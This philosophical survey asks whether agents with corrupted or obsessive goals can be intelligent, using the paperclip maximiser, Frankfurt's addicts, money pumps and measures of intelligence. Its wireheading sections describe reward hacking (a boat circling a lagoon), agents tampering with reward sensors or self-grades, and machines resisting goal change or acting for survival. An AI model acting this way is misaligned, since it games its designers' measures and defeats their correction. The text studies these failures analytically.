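# Whether an agent with corrupted or obsessive goals can be highly intelligent

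## What the question asks

An agent is anything that acts to bring something about, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether an agent can be highly intelligent when its goals are corrupted or obsessive. A corrupted goal differs from the one that the agent's designer or earlier self intended it to have, or that its training was meant to produce. An obsessive goal crowds out nearly everything else. Much of the disagreement concerns an imagined machine called the paperclip maximiser, a highly capable AI whose only goal is more paperclips.

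In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) gave an early description of a highly intelligent agent with an obsessive goal. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist any attempt to change that goal as strongly as it could. In his example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

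According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky first described the paperclip maximizer, on a mailing list, and has since said that he meant a different accident. In his version, people give the AI a sensible goal, but its internal processes settle on another one that looks arbitrary to humans. The new name is meant to stop readers assuming that somebody asked an AI to make paperclips, though both accidents produce the same kind of agent.

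Some people read the story as describing a brilliant agent with a worthless aim. The AI Alignment Forum page takes this view and answers the objection that the machine's conduct looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. The conduct would be stupid for a human, because it would wreck nearly everything humans value for its own sake, such as life, love and variety. The machine values none of those things, so it is succeeding by its own standards.

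Other people hear the same story and conclude that nothing so fixated could be brilliant. In an interview extract in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that a system which pursued one goal monomaniacally, while oblivious to goals such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". "Oblivious" could mean that the machine doesn't know people object to becoming paperclips, or that it knows and doesn't care. Only the ignorant machine is missing a fact about the world, and that fact matters because people who object will fight back. Pinker's remark therefore fits the ignorant machine much better than the indifferent one. Bostrom, who included superhuman social skills in his definition of superintelligence, plainly had the indifferent one in mind.

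Pinker has a separate reason for doubt. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he rejected a single scale of intelligence that runs upward to an "everything-deducer", and said that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds". He was objecting to the machine's supposed powers, whatever its goal. Taken by itself, the remark makes it harder to call the machine stupid, since a system that turns a planet into paperclips has performed well relative to its goal and its world.

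The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* argues at greater length for the same reaction. The poster imagines putting every algorithm that can run on finite hardware into a robot body in a simulated Earth, then keeping the one with the highest expected number of paperclips over a long period. The winner can't question the goal it spends its whole existence on or reprogram itself with another, since that would mean fewer paperclips. It must also either ignore ethics or regard making paperclips as highly ethical, and any ability it has to carry lessons from one field into another can't extend to its own goals. The poster thinks any one of these gaps might have a quick fix, but that a machine with all of them probably has a bundle of narrow skills and no general intelligence.

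A commenter replied that most people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a system that can solve many problems in many environments, and that some such systems can't question their own final goals. The commenter said it was fine to care about self-questioning, but that the poster was unlikely to change how people use the term. The two seem to disagree partly about what "AGI" means.

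### Four terms

We need a way to describe the agent without calling it intelligent or stupid, so that we can tell how much of the argument is about the word "intelligent".

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano alone in the evening for pleasure has playing as a final goal. An instrumental goal is what an agent pursues only because it serves a final goal. Most people go to the dentist, for example, only to get rid of a toothache. For the paperclip maximiser, factories, computers and even its own survival are all instrumental goals.

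An agent's goal structure consists of its final goals, their relative weights, and the process that keeps or changes them. A new father who no longer minds missing the football has a changed goal structure, though he may like football as much as anyone. The maximiser's goal structure is as simple as possible, and Bostrom argued that this simplicity makes it stable. An agent with one clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of replacing it. The maximiser would refuse to become something that wants poetry, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom added that this reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal. This caveat is easy to forget when people argue from human cases to machines, or from machines to humans.

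Competence is how well an agent predicts, plans and acts to reach a given goal, whether or not the goal is worthwhile. A driver who always finds the quickest route across town is competent at finding routes whether she is taking a patient to hospital or moving stolen goods.

In these terms, the paperclip maximiser is enormously competent and has a single final goal, which no process in its goal structure would ever replace. Both camps can accept this description, but they still disagree about whether to call the maximiser intelligent.

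### Why it matters what counts as intelligent

"Intelligent," like many words, is both a description and a compliment. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which both describes her as willing to face risk and evaluates her positively. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a label that Pekka Väyrynen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, traces to Bernard Williams's 1985 book. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate without describing much. We learn little about what happened from hearing that an act was bad, but if it was selfish, we know that someone put themselves first.

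*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that intelligence is thick in this sense, because the word expresses praise while also purporting to describe facts about people's abilities. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) extends the point to machines, arguing that every definition of AGI rests on some view of which goals are worthwhile. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and so treats other work as mattering less. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes a standard for "true intelligence" but concedes that the phrase expresses approval, which purely descriptive terms would avoid.

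If that is right, someone who refuses to call the maximiser intelligent may only be withholding praise, much as people hesitate to call a man courageous when he runs great risks for a vile cause, even if they don't doubt that he ran them. How far this explains the refusal depends on whether the evaluation is part of what a thick word means or only something people usually do with it. Väyrynen's entry leaves that question open because philosophers haven't settled it. If the evaluation is only usual, a speaker can call the maximiser intelligent without complimenting it, but if it is part of the meaning, the speaker has to cancel the praise.

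One option is to replace the loaded word "intelligence" with a technical term. Researchers on human intelligence have tried this with Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that represents what performances on different mental tests have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li doubt that this removes values, because somebody still has to decide which abilities are worth studying and what the results are for. "Competence" is another such replacement. The term is clear, but because it is neutral about goals, anyone who thinks that intelligence includes judging one's own goals will say that it leaves out the interesting part.

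People draw practical conclusions from how the word "intelligent" is used. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* claims that a machine with a silly goal isn't truly intelligent, and takes this as grounds for hope that AI is much less dangerous than people think. Pinker also used "artificially stupid" in an argument against doomsday fears. But a machine that doesn't deserve to be called intelligent can still run the factories. The reassurance is justified only if something limits what the machine can do, and a strict definition of intelligence can't establish such a limit. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence can lead to the opposite mistake, because it lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which the machine outdoes us. A paperclip maximiser can be wise if wisdom is sound judgement about what leads to what. But if wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting,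 a wise paperclip maximiser is close to a contradiction, and a reader who accepts the definition may have conceded more than they realised.

### Chalmers's test

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a way to tell how much of a dispute is about words. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

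Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about the subject. His test is to bar the suspect word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can go on to argue about that sentence. If they can't, it was probably wholly verbal. For example, two people arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But two people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

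The test's result depends on who is arguing, since a dispute over the same sentence can be a quibble between one pair of people and a real disagreement between another. The test can also fail for a few very basic words. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral dispute. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns more generally that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words with care.

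### What remains when the word is gone

Suppose Ana says the paperclip maximiser is highly intelligent and Ben says it isn't. They could try to state their disagreement without the words "intelligent", "smart", "brilliant" and "stupid". For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side its own stipulated term. Let intelligence-A be high competence across many kinds of goals and surroundings, which is close to the account of general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Let intelligence-B be intelligence-A plus the ability to examine one's final goals and drop those that don't withstand scrutiny. Ana and Ben may well agree that the maximiser, as Bostrom describes it, has intelligence-A and lacks intelligence-B. If they also agree about everything else, their dispute was only about the word "intelligent".

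Usually they won't agree about everything else. Three questions survive the ban:

1. Can a highly competent agent with such a goal exist at all?
2. Would growing competence tend to repair the goal?
3. Does the agent lack something that deserves the name of reason or wisdom, however competent it is?

*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* claims that an army of robots running on narrow, unquestioning programs would generally lose to an army with true general intelligence, because the second army would see connections that the first one missed and would know the limits of its own knowledge. That claim may be false, but it is about which army would win rather than about definitions. The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, named by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final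 goal. If Ana and Ben agreed that a machine fixated on paperclips could never plan better than a dull child, both would call it unintelligent. If they agreed that it could out-plan all of humanity, Ben would accept that it was intelligent only if his doubts had been about its abilities, which is true of some sceptics but not others.

Whether such an agent would repair its own goals is a separate question, because the agent might be possible and still not last. Richard Loosemore, in a paper on AI doomsday scenarios, calls those scenarios logically incoherent and expects that such a system would immediately detect the contradiction in its design and modify itself to become safe. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Luke Muehlhauser tells the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that he is confused about why an intelligent system would ever decide that its final goal was "stupid" and change it,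 given that keeping the goal helps to achieve it. The two sides predict different behaviour from the same machine, so their disagreement does not depend on how "intelligent" is defined.

The question about reason or wisdom is the hardest to pin down. It arises when two people already agree about everything the agent can and will do. The poster thinks an AI that maximises paperclips is making an intellectual mistake. One commenter disagrees, because what one ought to want is a different matter from what is the case. Another asks whether the trouble with psychopaths is really that they aren't smart enough to know that people don't want to be in pain. If Ana and Ben repeated the test with "reason", "wisdom" and "mistake" banned as well, they would soon be left with something like "it ought to have wanted something else" and no plainer way to say it. That might mean the dispute was verbal all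 along. But it might also be one of Chalmers's rare exceptions, where people still disagree but have no other words for the disagreement, so the difficulty of restating the question doesn't prove that it is empty.

Sorting the evidence and arguments by these three questions is useful because people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. A machine that performs superbly in pursuit of a bad goal bears on whether such agents can exist, but leaves open whether a more competent successor would keep the goal. A person who thinks clearly and still can't stop washing their hands may show that sharp thinking and a damaging drive can coexist, but whether that person is less than fully rational is a separate question. Someone could consistently hold that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, that it would never change its goal, and that it would be foolish.

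## Ways in which a goal structure can be defective

Most people would say that something is wrong with the paperclip maximiser's goal, but they may have quite different faults in mind. There are at least six:

- A trivial or alien goal seems worthless to onlookers, or makes no sense to them.
- A single insatiable goal is an obsessive goal that no amount of success can satisfy.
- A goal corrupted from its source has drifted away from the intended one.
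- With a corrupted success signal, the agent acts on the signal that reports success instead of on the thing that the signal is there to report. AI researchers call this wireheading.
- A rejected compulsion makes the agent do things that it would rather not do.
- Incoherent goals conflict in such a way that no ranking of outcomes fits them all.

One agent can have several of these defects. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has three: its goal is trivial, no number of paperclips satisfies that goal, and its programmers intended a different one. To test whether a defect by itself lowers competence, we can imagine adding it to an agent without changing the agent's memory, knowledge or reasoning, and ask whether the agent gets worse at reaching its goals.

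### Trivial, alien and single goals

Suppose a retired man decides to photograph every roundabout in Britain. To do it well, he must read maps, manage a budget, judge the weather and explain to others what he is doing. He would need much the same abilities to photograph rare orchids, and nobody would think that switching to orchids had made him more intelligent.

A machine that wanted the combined length of all the shadows on Earth to be a prime number of metres would have an alien goal, one harder for us to understand than a wish to photograph roundabouts. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argue that human goals depend on the environments in which our species developed, and that most possible goal systems are profoundly unlike ours. If they are right, calling a goal alien describes how much it differs from human goals, not how capable the agent is. But their claim is about all possible minds, and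 people may only ever build a small and fairly familiar selection of them.

Some goals are so easy that they require almost no competence. An agent that only wants to stay where it is may never need to plan anything, so we couldn't tell from its behavior whether it was highly intelligent. Such a goal gives the agent little reason to develop abilities, but it doesn't take away any the agent already has.

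A single goal doesn't have to make an agent less able. In *Obsessionality & compulsivity*, the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys (2011) uses "obsessionality" to mean being taken over by one theme. He finds it in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but also in elite athletes, chess players and scientists. In all of them, attending to the theme makes it come to mind more easily the next time. Denys doesn't regard obsessionality as pathological in itself, and he admits that it isn't clear what separates a scientist's obsession from a patient's.

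He also says that obsessionality is irrational by definition, because someone absorbed in details loses sight of the whole. A person afraid of burglars can check the front door lock for hours and fail to notice that the attic window is ajar. That person is bad at keeping burglars out because their attention is narrow. An agent that cared only about burglars, and thought clearly about them, would have checked all the windows first. It would also take an interest in the neighbours, the street lighting and the local unemployment rate. Narrow attention and a narrow goal may often occur together in people, so human fixation is a risky guide to a machine that has only the narrow goal.

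An insatiable goal is mostly a problem for others, not for the agent that has it. A collector who wants one particular stamp stops once he has it, but a paperclip maximiser can always use more metal. This makes the maximiser more dangerous, but not worse at planning.

### Goals that have strayed from their source

An instrumental goal can become a final goal. Suppose a woman takes a job in sales to pay for her children's schooling. Fifteen years later the children have left home, and she wants to top the sales table for its own sake. Her earlier self never intended this change, though she is probably better at selling than she has ever been.

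Corruption in this sense is a fact about an agent's history. If one team builds a paperclip maximiser on purpose, and another builds an identical machine while trying to make something kinder, only the second machine has a corrupted goal. Yet in the same surroundings both machines would behave identically. So corruption can't lower competence by itself, although its cause might. For example, a head injury that changes what somebody wants may also damage their memory.

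People tend to judge an agent by the goal they wanted it to have, so they can easily overlook how well it pursues the goal it actually has. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could score highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. It was good at scoring points, so anyone who calls it stupid is probably judging it by its racing.

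### Desires that the agent rejects

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the standard account of how people can be at odds with their own desires. It distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some other desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving, without wanting to take the drug, so that he can understand them better.

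Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone has a "second-order volition" when they want a particular desire to be their will. The doctor has no such volition in favour of his craving for the drug, because he wants it not to move him to act.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and who all end up taking the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants his desire to abstain to win, and it always loses.
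- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.
- The wanton addict has cravings, and perhaps aversions too, but no view about which of them should move him.

Psychologists call a thought or urge ego-dystonic when the person experiences it as alien, and ego-syntonic when they experience it as their own. The unwilling addict's craving is ego-dystonic and the willing addict's is ego-syntonic. Neither term fits the wanton, who has no stance on the craving. Sripada (2017) writes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that both addicts lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

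Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility rather than intelligence, but he noted that a wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order". An agent can work out how to get what it wants without considering whether to want it. But the paperclip maximiser is closer to the willing addict than to the wanton. Its resistance to any change of goal amounts to a preference about its own desires, and Frankfurt doesn't limit the reasons someone may have for a second-order volition.

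The willing addict can put his whole mind to getting the drug, but the unwilling addict works against himself. He might flush his supply down the toilet on Monday and buy more on Tuesday, and he may be ingenious about both. Discussing this case, the philosopher Scanlon describes an internal unfreedom that is bad from the addict's own point of view. Someone who thinks photographing roundabouts is a good hobby can deny that the photographer's goal is defective, but the unwilling addict is failing at what he is trying to do, whatever we think of drugs.

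Denys describes a young mother who has intrusive thoughts of harming her baby. She knows the thoughts are absurd, but she washes her hands to drive them away. She washes twelve times a day for about twenty-five minutes, which adds up to five hours a day if each wash takes that long. Even if her reasoning is as good as ever, she has much less time for everything else she wants to do.

Addiction and compulsion may differ, since Frankfurt's addict craves a drug while the mother wants relief from fear. Denys thinks a compulsion develops much as an addiction does, because the act helps at first, then has to grow to have the same effect, and finally stops helping. *Reclaiming obsessionality* notes that clinicians sometimes can't tell whether a patient's repeated behaviour is a compulsion or an addiction.

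A person's attitude to the urge can also change. *A way of relating to life; myself and others*, a study of how patients experience their eating disorders, found that the disorders became more ego-syntonic over time, until patients could talk about themselves only through the disorder. Such a patient might feel less inner conflict and pursue the harmful goal more effectively, without their life getting any better.

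### Goals that don't fit together

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again but has lost $3, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

A sane person can have circular preferences, even when each preference is reasonable on its own. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes in a cup of coffee. When they can't taste a difference, they prefer less sugar, so they prefer one lump to two and two lumps to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

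One reply is that a sensible agent would foresee the trick. It knows that if it held B, it would pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and less money. It likes that outcome less than keeping C, so it pays once for C and then refuses to trade C for B. It has bought something it preferred, and nobody has exploited it.

The trader can get round this by changing the order of the offers:

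1. The agent may pay 1 to keep A, which ends the trading.
2. If it declines, it may swap A for B at no charge, which also ends the trading.
3. If it declines again, it may swap A for C at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept that offer because it prefers C to A, so declining B would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave it with B. It prefers A to B even at a price of 1, so it pays 1 for A, which it could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

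The agent makes no mistake in its reasoning here, and its foresight leads it to pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences, and attributes the fault to the structure of those preferences.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that critics have disputed both steps of the classic money pump argument: that circular preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, and that this makes the agent irrational. He adds that the classic argument covers only circular preferences, so it doesn't apply to someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C.

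Another way to avoid the money pump is to treat paying for A after passing up a free A as a different outcome from simply paying for A, one the agent may dislike enough to refuse. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if people could draw such distinctions without limit, any series of choices would count as rational.

An agent that pays for something it could have kept for free has done badly by its own standards, whatever the argument shows about rationality. How much this matters depends on how much of its goal structure is circular. Someone with circular preferences about coffee may waste a little money and still be a superb engineer, but an agent whose main goals are circular could undo most of its own work. Incoherent goals and compulsions the agent rejects therefore damage its competence from within, which trivial or single goals need not do.

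### Wireheading

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes wireheading from most reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen measure of success. The boat in the lagoon exploited a score that counted targets correctly but was a poor measure of racing. To wirehead, it would have had to alter the score itself.

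In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out which kinds of agent would alter their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to change what it observes. At first the box changes nothing.

One of their agents is a reinforcement learner, which tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with its other observations, so it can set the box to show 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because the agent can get no more than full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better when p is greater than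 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that expects half the maximum reward will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. An agent that seeks a particular goal, and judges its success only by what it observes, sets the box to show that the goal has been achieved. An agent that wants to predict its observations sets the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that wants knowledge leaves the box alone, since it can't learn anything from observations it has written itself.

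Using the box affects these agents' competence differently. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. The reinforcement learner replaces only its reward, so it can still reason and observe its surroundings as well as before. It may need these abilities if the world can rewrite its program and so end its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable conditions, a reinforcement learner in such a world would behave like an agent whose only aim was to survive. Their agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power, and many of their arguments are informal, so the paper shows where such goals lead in principle rather than what any actual machine will do.

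Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. They distinguish true reward, which measures how well things are going by the designers' standards, from observed reward, the number that reaches the robot. A corruption function gives the observed reward that each true reward produces in a given situation. It leaves the number unchanged in a normal room but turns every number into 1, the maximum, in the shower. They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward the robot misses compared with an ideal agent that knew the facts from the start, and the regret of the robot in the shower is very high.

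Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot that wants true reward, and uses the sensor only as evidence of it, can do just as badly as one that wants high sensor readings. If the robot can learn about a situation only by being in it, nothing ever contradicts the shower's high reading. In their worst case, where ten situations might be corrupt and at most two are, either kind of robot loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at each step in the long run. If there is no limit on which readings might be false, then for every world in which the shower's reward is fake and the reward for baking cakes is real, there is another that gives exactly the same readings with the true rewards reversed, and the robot cannot tell which it is in.

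One remedy is to let the robot learn about the shower's falsely high reward reading from other sources, perhaps stories or a supervisor's careful judgement. If at most one source can mislead, three are enough to identify the true reward by majority vote. A robot that wants true reward will then learn to avoid the shower, and its average regret will fall to zero. But more information won't give a robot that wants a high reading any reason to leave. As with Pinker's monomaniacal machine, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the robot is ignorant of the true reward or indifferent to it.

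Africa and Ting tested something similar by training two small language models, using the grades the models gave their own answers as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news stories, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on simple arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right. So wireheading can displace the original task, but it doesn't have to. Giving oneself top marks is about the simplest kind of tampering, and larger models may behave differently.

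Whether wireheading is a failure depends on the agent's goal. Calling it a failure assumes that the goal is something other than the signal itself, such as a clean house or a well-written summary. If only the designers have that goal, the agent has failed them but may still be competent. If the agent has it too, it has made a serious mistake by its own standards. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends building agents that judge outcomes by their model of the world instead of by their raw inputs. Such an agent could recognize that short-circuiting a sensor leaves the house dirty. It would need an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent without one could fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

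Calling wireheading a success assumes that the signal is the agent's final goal. Ring and Orseau come close to assuming this when they write that "from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job". Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concludes that wireheading is an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable machines, although many people think such machines would choose not to do it. They may be right if the machine's final goal is something like a clean house, but wrong if it is a high reading of the signal.

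Medical terms don't settle which of the two verdicts is right. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) propose treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder, and say that wireheading can appear as delusion and addiction. "Delusion" is the wrong word for a reinforcement learner that knowingly programmed the box and still sees the rest of the world accurately. "Addiction" may fit, but it covers both Frankfurt's willing addict, who is getting what he wants, and his unwilling addict, who isn't.

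Watching the agent may not tell us what it wants either. Before the robot finds the shower, it will do the same chores whether it wants a clean house or a high sensor reading. Once it is in the shower, we could explain what the water has done to its sensor. If it then climbs out and picks up the mop, it probably wanted a clean house. If it stays, it may have wanted the reading all along, or it may be like an addict who wants to stop but can't.

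## What measures of intelligence say about such an agent

Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence that we can apply to the paperclip maximiser. Whether it rates as highly intelligent depends largely on who chooses the goal it is scored on. It does very well if the score counts paperclips and very badly if the score counts living humans.

### Universal intelligence

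Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula that gives any agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

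- π is the agent, which we can think of as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a factory. It determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
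- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but a random string of the same length does not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

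The formula has no symbol for what the agent wants. A tester can't explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines, so Legg and Hutter reward the right behaviour, as animal trainers do. The dog may only ever want treats, but the trainer can make the treat depend on any trick. In the same way, the tester sets the goal in each environment by deciding what earns reward there.

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first rewards making paperclips, the second rewards winning at draughts and the third rewards translating letters. Here are some invented results for three agents:

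| Agent | Paperclips (1/2) | Draughts (1/4) | Letters (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Clip-maker that ignores other rewards | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Clip-maker that knows reward buys clips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

The second agent's score, for example, is 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.1, or about 0.54. The highest possible score is 0.875, the sum of the weights.

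Both clip-makers have the same final goal, but one scores below the flexible agent and the other above it. So the measure depends on how well an agent pursues the rewards assigned to it, and the worth of its own goal makes no difference. The third agent doesn't care about draughts, but it wins because winning gets it clips.

The second agent's low score is harder to interpret, because a high score requires competence but a low one could reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of interest. The agent may not be intelligent enough to see that winning at draughts would get it more paperclips. Or it may have worked out, correctly, that winning wouldn't get it any, and so it moves the pieces at random while it thinks about making them. A grandmaster who wants his small daughter to win also plays badly. An agent that wanted as little reward as possible would need to understand what earns reward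 just as well as an agent that wanted a lot, and it would use that understanding to bring its score down towards zero. Legg and Hutter allow for this when they call a random agent the least intelligent, leaving aside agents that are "actively trying to perform badly".

AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, is at the top of the scale. Nobody can build it, because no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) exactly. AIXI pursues only reward and never reconsiders that goal, so on this definition the most intelligent agent possible has an obsessive goal.

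AIXI also raises the problem of wireheading. Legg and Hutter admit that their framework would become meaningless if agents had complete control over their rewards, and suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that assigns reward based on the state of the world, but for simplicity they make this system part of the environment.

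The weights are another difficulty. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights don't affect the score of an agent that does equally well everywhere, but they can greatly change a specialist's. If the paperclip environment were the most complex of the three instead of the simplest, the single-minded clip-maker would fall from 0.54 to 0.20, while the other two agents would keep their scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that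 keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards before.

Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach an agent's exact score in the limit, so turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences instead of assigned rewards. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, we need to know how the agent ranks the possible outcomes and have some way of counting them. We then find the fraction of outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the more powerful the agent.

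Suppose a heap of wire could end up in 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and a machine produces the one it ranks highest, a heap of paperclips. Only 1 arrangement in 1,024 is that good by the machine's ranking, and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, so the machine has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. An arrangement barely in the best quarter would be worth only 2 bits. Suppose also that a farmer wanted the wire for a fence and ranks the paperclips last. By his ranking, all 1,024 arrangements are at least as good as the one he got, so the same outcome is worth 0 bits.

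The paperclip maximiser is therefore immensely powerful by this measure, which uses only the agent's own ranking of outcomes. The measure must also account for what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this with a default distribution, which can represent our beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing. An agent that only wants to stay where it is gets almost no bits for staying there, because it would probably have stayed anyway.

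Bits of optimisation power measure how small a target the agent hit, which isn't quite the same as how intelligent it was. A lottery winner who beats odds of 1 in 16 million has achieved about 24 bits by buying a ticket. Legg and Hutter try to exclude luck by scoring expected success. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any sensible person is saying yes, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live, and would then score higher on optimisation power for that evening than someone who had noticed it and said yes.

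Bits of optimization also don't measure how hard the work was. *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions a program that plays provably correct draughts, and such a program plays a perfect game automatically.

The measure is harder to apply to some of the defective goal structures. An agent with circular preferences has no ranking of outcomes, so it has no score. Frankfurt's unwilling addict seems to have two rankings. Buying the drug is a success according to the desires that move him, but a failure according to the desires he wants to be moved by. We would have to decide which ranking is really his before we could calculate his score in bits.

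### Learning speed and mental tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks we should be less impressed by success of any kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, and he treats skill as only the output of this process. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks go beyond both.

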